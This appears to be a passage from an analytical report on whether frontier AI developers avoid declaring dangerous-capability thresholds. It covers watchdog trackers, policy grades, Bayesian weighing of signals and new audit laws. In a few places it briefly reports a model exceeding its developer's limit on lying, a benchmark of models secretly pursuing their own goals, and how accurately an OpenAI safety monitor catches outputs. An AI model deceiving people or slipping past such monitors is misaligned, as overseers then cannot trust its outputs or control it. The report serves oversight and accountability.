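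A company that wanted to avoid a designation might do this, dropping a threshold once a model had passed it. But xAI had never put the draft into effect. Stein-Perlman also notes that xAI may have meant the thresholds to apply to a model with its safeguards on, not to its underlying capability, or may have decided that these tests could no longer show that a model was safe. Stelling and colleagues repeat the finding but cite AI Lab Watch for it, so the two accounts are one observation.

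### Grading

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

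The reviewers worked mainly from public material, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. All three companies that received failing grades are among those four. Companies that do less about safety may also be less willing to discuss it, but not answering also gives reviewers less to credit, so readers cannot tell from the grades alone how much a low grade reflects weak safety work and how much it reflects missing information.

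The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". Outsiders can check this finding against the frameworks, which they can't do with an overall grade. The finding fits Anthropic's version 3.0 well. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI still had a commitment to halt development at Critical after it added its clause about rivals. Like the complaints about version 3.0, the finding is more a criticism of the policies than evidence of avoidance.

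In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the Midas Project (2025) graded sixteen companies that had promised to publish policies with red-line risk evaluations by February 10, 2025. It found that ten had not fulfilled every component of the promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework dated a week before the deadline. The count of ten therefore combines companies that published nothing with companies whose documents the group found incomplete.

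Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks, scoring twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a framework never mentions scores 0%, and firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

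These scores would barely register even an extreme case of avoidance. The overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts, and thresholds belong mainly to the part on risk analysis. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34

Suppose Anthropic had deleted everything that earned it points for risk analysis, including its thresholds. Its score would have been

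(26 + 0 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 29

It would probably have lost a few points elsewhere too, but it could still have ranked second of the twelve, behind OpenAI's 33%, even with no thresholds left for a model to cross.

Graders also disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score explicit commitments, whereas other graders also count safety research, model cards and the like. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about training data, computing power and other topics, so a company could score well on it and still wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

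One reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the project's launch post, questioned whether a score based on companies' activities captures what matters. The site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad, but the reader thought their position gave them worse incentives than a developer inside a large technology company with other revenue. This objection is especially relevant here because designation avoidance depends on what a company stands to lose.

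### Alleging a breach

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex mainly about what the rule required, since OpenAI had supplied most of the facts in its own system card. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

News coverage can make an allegation look like a finding. Fortune revised Nolan's story about the dispute on the day it appeared, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim and moving the company's denial higher in the text. The revision left the underlying facts unchanged, so someone who had cited the system card instead would have had nothing to correct.

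The allegation that xAI broke its limit on lying reached the press more slowly. About a month after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* credited AI Lab Watch with pointing out a violation that nobody had previously reported. The story appeared in the week California's governor signed SB 53. xAI had published the score behind the allegation itself, so the delay shows how few people check model cards against the rules.

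### One deletion, from discovery to reply

In March 2025, the Midas Project reported that several promises had disappeared the previous week from the transparency hub on Anthropic's website. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had made these promises in July 2023 at the Biden administration's request. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the missing text included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Pledges about AI-generated sexual abuse images remained.

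Anthropic appears to have given no notice of the change and did not immediately respond to a request for comment. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

Anthropic now has an overview, last updated in July 2026, of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. It arranges the overview by theme because the sets of commitments overlap. This is a sensible way to avoid repetition, but it makes a particular pledge from 2023 harder to check.

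The Midas Project's entry is reliable as a record of the deletion, because Clark's reply addressed the company's intentions, not whether the text had been removed. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic abandoned the promises, since a company can delete a promise from a web page without withdrawing it. Still, outsiders will find it harder to hold a company to a promise they can no longer read. The deletion was unannounced, but it is not evidence of designation avoidance, because neither of the missing pledges concerned a capability threshold.

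Trackers can add to the evidence by questioning the developer. Mowshowitz reported that when the Midas Project asked Google about Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google gave an answer that it later corrected. Without the question, later documents would have had no statement to contradict. A developer's reply can also show that a suspicion was mistaken, so trackers have good reason to publish it in full.

### How far to trust them

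Stelling and colleagues' scores are the easiest to check. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, more than 100,000 words, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see where the disagreement lies. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They warn that they credit a company for describing a process, not for designing it well. A company can therefore score well even if its thresholds are too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

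A log needs dated copies of the text before and after each change. METR's list has them for successive versions of a framework, but the only record of an unannounced edit to a web page may be in the tracker's own files. Zhu uses trackers for leads and then finds the original documents, which is the right practice for anyone building a case on a log entry.

Ordinary mistakes are another reason to go back to the documents. Gallagher's "honesty rate" for Grok 4.1 Thinking was almost certainly a slip. In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements* report, METR refers at one point to "all three policies", probably a phrase left over from an earlier edition, though the report covers twelve. Neither mistake does much harm, but nobody had corrected either one in the published text.

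Some trackers are also campaigners. In June 2025, the Midas Project campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company and published a critical dossier, "The OpenAI Files", with the Tech Oversight Project. Their *New Report from Tech Watchdogs Exposes OpenAI's Troubled History* (2025) describes both as independent research organisations but does not name their funders. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that its reviewers include prominent researchers with similar concerns.

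A campaign group that looks for broken promises will probably notice and log more weakened commitments than strengthened ones. A single well-documented entry can still be reliable, because the group's motives don't change what two versions of a document contain. But the share of critical entries in such a log is not a reliable estimate of how often companies weaken their policies.

METR and SaferAI are closer to the companies. METR offers to help developers that are considering a framework, and Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 it became one of four organisations with agreements to assess OpenAI's work from the inside. Working with companies gives METR better information but also a reason to stay on good terms with them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, and SaferAI researchers then ranked that framework third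 of twelve. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's role, and readers can check their reasons for the scores.

Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials were sceptical of the outside evaluators best placed to review AI models because of the evaluators' perceived ideology. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. These ties are a reason to check the reviewers' conclusions, but they do not show that any particular measurement is wrong.

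Coverage is thinnest for Chinese and smaller developers. Stelling and colleagues could grade only companies with frameworks. This excluded Alibaba and DeepSeek, along with six companies that had made the Seoul promise but published none, including Zhipu AI and Minimax from China and Mistral from France. The AI Safety Index covers Alibaba and DeepSeek, but has no survey answers from either. The recent failures Gallagher describes all concern American companies. If a log has no entries for a Chinese developer, the most likely reason is that nobody was tracking that developer.

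Mistral objected to the AI Safety Index on different grounds, telling Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, because their customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to indicators that reward monitoring users, which a developer cannot do when other people run the model. But it does not explain why Mistral had no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their count, since a developer can test a model before release whether or not the weights are public.

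Some of this work also depends on very few people. Stein-Perlman writes AI Lab Watch's posts in the first person singular. Tyler Johnston is both the Midas Project's executive director and the press contact on its releases. If one person changes jobs, a log may stop, and later readers could mistake the gap for a period in which companies changed nothing.

### What being watched does to developers

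Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of the companies now take part, when at first there was little or no interest. Their participation suggests that some companies care about their reputation. But Tegmark was promoting his own project, and answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model.

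Developers also keep better records than they used to. Several publish changelogs, Anthropic provides redlines for most of its updates, and NVIDIA now has the framework that METR had listed as missing. Trackers may have contributed to this improvement, as may the Californian and European rules, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

Scrutiny can also encourage companies to promise or disclose less. When Google released the Deep Think upgrade without a safety report, Nathan Calvin, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, warned of "really bad incentives if companies that do nothing get a free pass" while companies that disclose risks face scrutiny.

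In theory, grading should discourage vague wording, because Stelling and colleagues give it lower scores. However, a company could raise its score just by writing better promises. A company that copied its peers' highest-scoring commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without changing anything it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

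The prospect of legal penalties may have done more than trackers to make commitments vaguer. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues also judged the older policy more comprehensive. If Gallagher is right, the state can enforce only the vaguer of the two documents. A company might choose this arrangement on its lawyers' advice even if there were no trackers, so the case is better evidence about the effect of penalties than of trackers.

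xAI's limit on lying is the most suggestive case of trackers making a commitment less checkable. AI Lab Watch pointed out a model that exceeded the limit, Drew's story publicised the breach, and by June 2026 xAI's framework no longer had the number.

xAI may have dropped the number because critics caught it breaking the rule and it learned not to publish numbers that others could check. It may also have dropped the number because critics convinced it that the rule was useless. AI Lab Watch had called the limit "very silly", because the benchmark has little to do with whether a model would secretly pursue goals of its own.

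## How much should several signals together change an outsider's mind?

An outsider who finds three weak signals about the same model needs to estimate how much evidence each one provides. Without those estimates, the outsider may dismiss each signal because it has an innocent explanation, or treat the three together as proof.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times more probable an observation is if avoidance is taking place than if it is not:

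likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the developer is avoiding ÷ chance of it if the developer is not

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is useless. Anything above 1 counts towards avoidance, and anything below 1 counts against it. The outsider starts with the odds of avoidance before seeing the evidence and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

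The hypothesis has to stay the same for every signal. In this section, the hypothesis is designation avoidance for one particular model, whether or not anyone lied. The claim that executives knowingly lied is narrower, so it needs a lower starting probability. Its likelihood ratios would also be smaller, because honest people under pressure produce many of the same signals.

### Why common signals are weak

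Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments loosened them. Suppose the rate is the same among developers that aren't avoiding designation. Even if avoiders loosened every commitment they changed, the likelihood ratio for one loosened commitment would be 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. That would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of avoidance from 20% to 25%.

The 75% covers all the developers, and nobody knows which of them, if any, were avoiding a designation, so the true rate among non-avoiders is unknown. But the maximum ratio changes little under other assumptions. If avoiders made a fifth of the changes, and every one was a weakening, the rate among the other developers would be (0.75 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 69%, and the maximum ratio would be 1.45. If avoiders made half the changes, again all weakenings, the maximum ratio would be 2.

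A single decision to make a document more flexible could produce ten weakenings in one revision, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.33 by itself ten times, which gives about 18. A weakening of the exact threshold that a forthcoming model was about to cross is much better evidence, because it should be rarer among developers with nothing to avoid.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer avoided a designation for a new model, then finds three signals.

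| Signal | Chance if avoiding | Chance if not avoiding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer loosened a threshold just before release | 40% | 15% | 2.67 |
| The documentation lag was long | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |
| An outside tester found the capability that the developer had ruled out | 50% | 10% | 5 |

From a starting probability of 20%, the loosened threshold alone would raise it to 40%, the lag alone to 29%, and the external result alone to 56%. If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 22.2. The odds become 0.25 × 22.2, or about 5.6, which is a probability of 85%.

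Signals are independent here if, within each group (avoiders and non-avoiders), developers that show one signal are no more likely than the rest to show another. Signals are often not independent. A company rushing a launch may finish both its policy revision and its system card late, so both signals have the same innocent cause.

Suppose that half of the innocent developers that loosen a threshold just before release also publish their documentation late, instead of the usual 30%. Among developers that loosen a threshold, a long lag is then as common without avoidance as with it, so its ratio is 50 ÷ 50, or 1, and it no longer affects the result. The other two ratios multiply to 13.3, and the probability of avoidance falls to 77%.

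The external result matters most in this example, so it deserves the most checking. If outside tests are easier than the developer's threshold, their results will often contradict innocent rule-outs. If that happens 25% of the time instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 5 to 2 and the final probability, excluding the lag, falls from 77% to 57%.

A missing signal also counts as evidence if someone checked for it. If no outsider has tested the model, the external result has a ratio of 1, and the other two signals, treated as independent, bring the probability to 53%. If an outsider has tested it and did not find the capability, the ratio is 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56, and the probability is 38%. A critic who omits the checks that found nothing will overstate the case.

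The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability.

| Probability before the evidence | All three signals, treated as independent | Lag dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 41% |
| 10% | 71% | 60% |
| 20% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 96% | 93% |

There is no list of confirmed cases to calculate a starting probability from, so an outsider has to estimate it from what the developer stood to lose from a designation. It should be low if the model was far below the threshold or the developer already had the safeguards in place, and higher if a designation would have stopped a launch. Evidence of internal pressure to declare capabilities absent, like the insider's account from Anthropic, should also be included in the starting probability, but then it can't be counted again as a signal.

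Two people who start at 5% and 50% can agree about every document and still end up at 41% and 93%. Stating their likelihood ratios separately from their starting probabilities lets them see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the company.

### The developers that publish most

An outsider can find a signal only if the developer left something to examine. Critics can compare far more in Anthropic's nine versions and its redlines than in xAI's unexplained revisions. Zhu knew of three framework versions that could not be retrieved. A developer without a framework has made no promise about designations, so nobody can catch it avoiding a designation.

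Suppose an outsider who reads everything a candid developer publishes will find an apparent contradiction 60% of the time if the developer is avoiding a designation, and 30% of the time if it is not. A secretive developer publishes so little that the figures are 6% and 3%. The ratio for finding a contradiction is 2 in both cases. But if neither developer is avoiding a designation, critics will find an apparent contradiction to hold against the candid one ten times as often.

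A clean record also lowers suspicion more for the candid developer than for the secretive one. For the candid developer, the ratio for finding nothing is 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57, which lowers a 20% suspicion to about 12%. For the secretive one, it is 94 ÷ 97, or 0.97, which leaves the suspicion almost unchanged.

The number of signals found is a poor way to compare companies. It is better to ask first what an outsider could have seen if the developer had been avoiding a designation, and to treat a short or missing record as missing evidence. A company's decision to publish less could itself be a signal if it came just before a worrying model, but legal advice and fear of critics can also lead to that decision.

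### Designations made without proof

Some evidence counts against avoidance. In 2025, two of the leading developers each made a burdensome designation that they could not prove was necessary.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards. The company wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers that block help with weapons and required a moderate amount of extra computing.

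On July 17, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run software, as High in biology. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025).

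If developers avoided designations whenever they could, neither of these designations would have been likely, because both companies could have pointed to mixed evidence and ruled the capability out. However, the designations would also be expected from a company that avoids a designation only until its safeguards are ready.

Anthropic had begun preparing its safeguards before it needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but Anthropic expected that models in the near future might. When Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on important tests, the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. By then it had most of what the label required, and it had just narrowed the security standard. Its policy also still defaulted to designation, so Anthropic was partly following its own rule when it applied the label.

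OpenAI's designation followed a similar pattern. OpenAI described its earlier models as "already on the cusp" of High and argued that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. But by some measures, ChatGPT agent improved very little on o3. It scored no higher than earlier models on OpenAI's virology questions. SecureBio, which tested it for OpenAI, found it performed about as well as o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining many sources.

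SecureBio did find an improvement on tasks that depended on online research. On ten very hard biology questions, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favours the newer model. But SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent could combine several parts of a dangerous project in one conversation, which gave OpenAI a reason to treat the agent differently from o3.

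AI Lab Watch's post *ChatGPT Agent* argues for suspicion on the grounds that OpenAI had not really ruled out dangerous biological capability in its earlier models and had never explained why o3 did not give novices meaningful help. ChatGPT agent was the first model for which OpenAI's safety argument depended on safeguards, not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities. On this reading, OpenAI changed the label when it had safeguards to rely on.

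Those safeguards may have been incomplete. The same post reports that OpenAI's refusal training prevented 88% and 97% of bad outputs on two sets of test questions, and that its monitor scored 84% on another. It also says OpenAI did not make clear whether it had met its own High standard for security. If it had not, OpenAI applied the label before all the safeguards were ready, which would count in its favour on designation and against it on compliance.

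There is also an innocent reason to expect labels and safeguards to arrive together. A responsible developer that sees a threshold approaching will start work on safeguards early and try to finish before its models reach it. The frameworks encourage this, so a designation that arrives with its safeguards in place may show that the policy worked.

Such a case can settle little, as some more invented figures show. Suppose one company avoids designations only when its safeguards are unready, and another is unbiased. When safeguards are ready, the first designates a borderline model 80% of the time and the second 90%. A designation then has a ratio of 0.89, which lowers a 20% suspicion to 18%. When safeguards are not ready, the rates might be 10% and 60%, so a designation has a ratio of 0.17 and lowers the suspicion to 4%.

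The designations of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are much closer to the first situation. They are strong evidence against the view that developers always avoid designations, but only slight evidence against the view that developers avoid the ones they don't yet have the safeguards for. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label soon after ChatGPT agent, but that label adds even less, because OpenAI had already built the safeguards. The Astra designation is better evidence, because OpenAI was still tightening its controls and had paused some of its work.

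### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated internal records are far more informative than public documents because an innocent developer's records would seldom look incriminating. If a developer's tests first showed the capability in February and it finished its safeguards in June, an outsider would want to know what it told the public in between.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Innocent explanation that might remain |
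|---|---|---|
| Internal test logs | Every run with its date and settings, including results missing from the system card | Staff left out a run because the test was faulty |
| Dated drafts of a capability assessment | Whether the conclusion changed, when, and at whose request | New results arrived between the drafts |
| Whistleblower accounts | What people said about the release schedule while they were deciding | The witness saw only part of the decision or has a grievance |
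| Auditor access | How the logs and drafts compare with the developer's own rules | The rules left the decision to judgement |

Test logs would be especially useful for finding motivated judgement, because they would show whether a team repeated tests after alarming scores but not after reassuring ones.

Suppose an auditor finds a draft designating a model as High, followed by a final version ruling High out, with no new tests in between. If this happens in 30% of avoidance cases and 1% of other cases, the likelihood ratio is 30. That finding alone would raise the probability of avoidance from 20% to 88%, slightly more than the three public signals do together in the worked example. These figures are invented too, but the 1% is easier to defend than a similar figure for any public signal.

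### What the audit laws would open up

Illinois has gone furthest towards giving someone outside the company this access. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). New York's law required only one audit, when a developer became large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

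The audits do not begin until January 1, 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must then receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must list the kinds of information it reviewed and describe any material departures from the law's requirements, which include a requirement that the developer follow its own framework.

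The public will see only a summary and a redacted copy, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted copy. Freedom-of-information law doesn't require state agencies to release an unredacted report or the auditor's working papers.

The larger limitation is that the audit checks compliance. If a framework leaves designation to the developer's judgement, an auditor could correctly find that the developer followed every step without judging whether it reached the right answer. TechNet, an industry group, objected during the debate that the law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. That worry is fair, because two auditors might disagree about the same model. But an auditor who avoids subjective questions will miss most designation avoidance.

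The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would not protect a company that knowingly published a false rule-out, but it might protect a team that had sincerely persuaded itself, provided its conclusion was reasonable. The ban therefore works better against deliberate avoidance than against motivated judgement, which may be more common. Violating the Act can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation.

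The Act also protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, the employees most likely to know how a designation was decided. They may report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protections do not cover reports to a newspaper or a watchdog, so a true account of avoidance could reach the Attorney General without changing the public record.

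California has started by regulating the auditors. In September 2026, according to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and Senate Bill 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes minimum standards for audits under other state laws. If the final version works the same way, it will make audits more trustworthy but won't require any developer to be audited.

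Embedded evaluators could provide useful access sooner. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. By November, OpenAI had agreements with METR and three others. An embedded evaluator might see a designation being decided instead of reading about it afterwards.

How much the public learns will depend on the terms of the evaluator's arrangement with the company. An evaluator who can test a model but can't read the internal assessment is only a better-placed external tester. One who can read everything but needs the company's permission to publish may know the answer and be unable to share it. The most useful right would be to state publicly whether the evaluator agrees with each designation and rule-out, without revealing technical details. The company could still end the arrangement, since it began as a voluntary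 promise.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Until outsiders have this evidence, they have to decide what to do with a probability like 60% or 77%. A false accusation can damage an honest company and expose it to a legal investigation. It also gives other developers a reason to publish less and makes people less likely to believe the accuser next time. If outsiders miss a real case, people may use a dangerous model without the safeguards the developer promised, and other companies may learn that avoidance works.

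Let *F* be the harm of a false accusation, *M* the harm of a missed case, and *p* the probability of avoidance. Accusing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Accusing is better when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation is half as harmful as a missed case, the outsider should speak up when the probability of avoidance is above 33%. If it is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 75%. The worked example reaches 77%, just above the higher threshold, but would fall below it if the starting probability were 10% instead of 20%.

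The formula can overstate the harm of missing a case, because it assumes that a correct accusation would fix the problem, when the company may ignore it. The formula also assumes that the only choices are to accuse or say nothing.

An outsider can ask the developer for a test date, an elicitation method or an explanation of a changed threshold. Asking does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it is worth doing even when the suspicion is only 20% likely to be right, and the answer may be better evidence than anything in the system card. If the answer is poor, the outsider can argue publicly that the developer's results do not support its rule-out. This argument does not depend on the company's motives, and readers can check it against the documents. Accusing the company of hiding a capability to protect a launch requires evidence of motive, which is still mostly inside the company.
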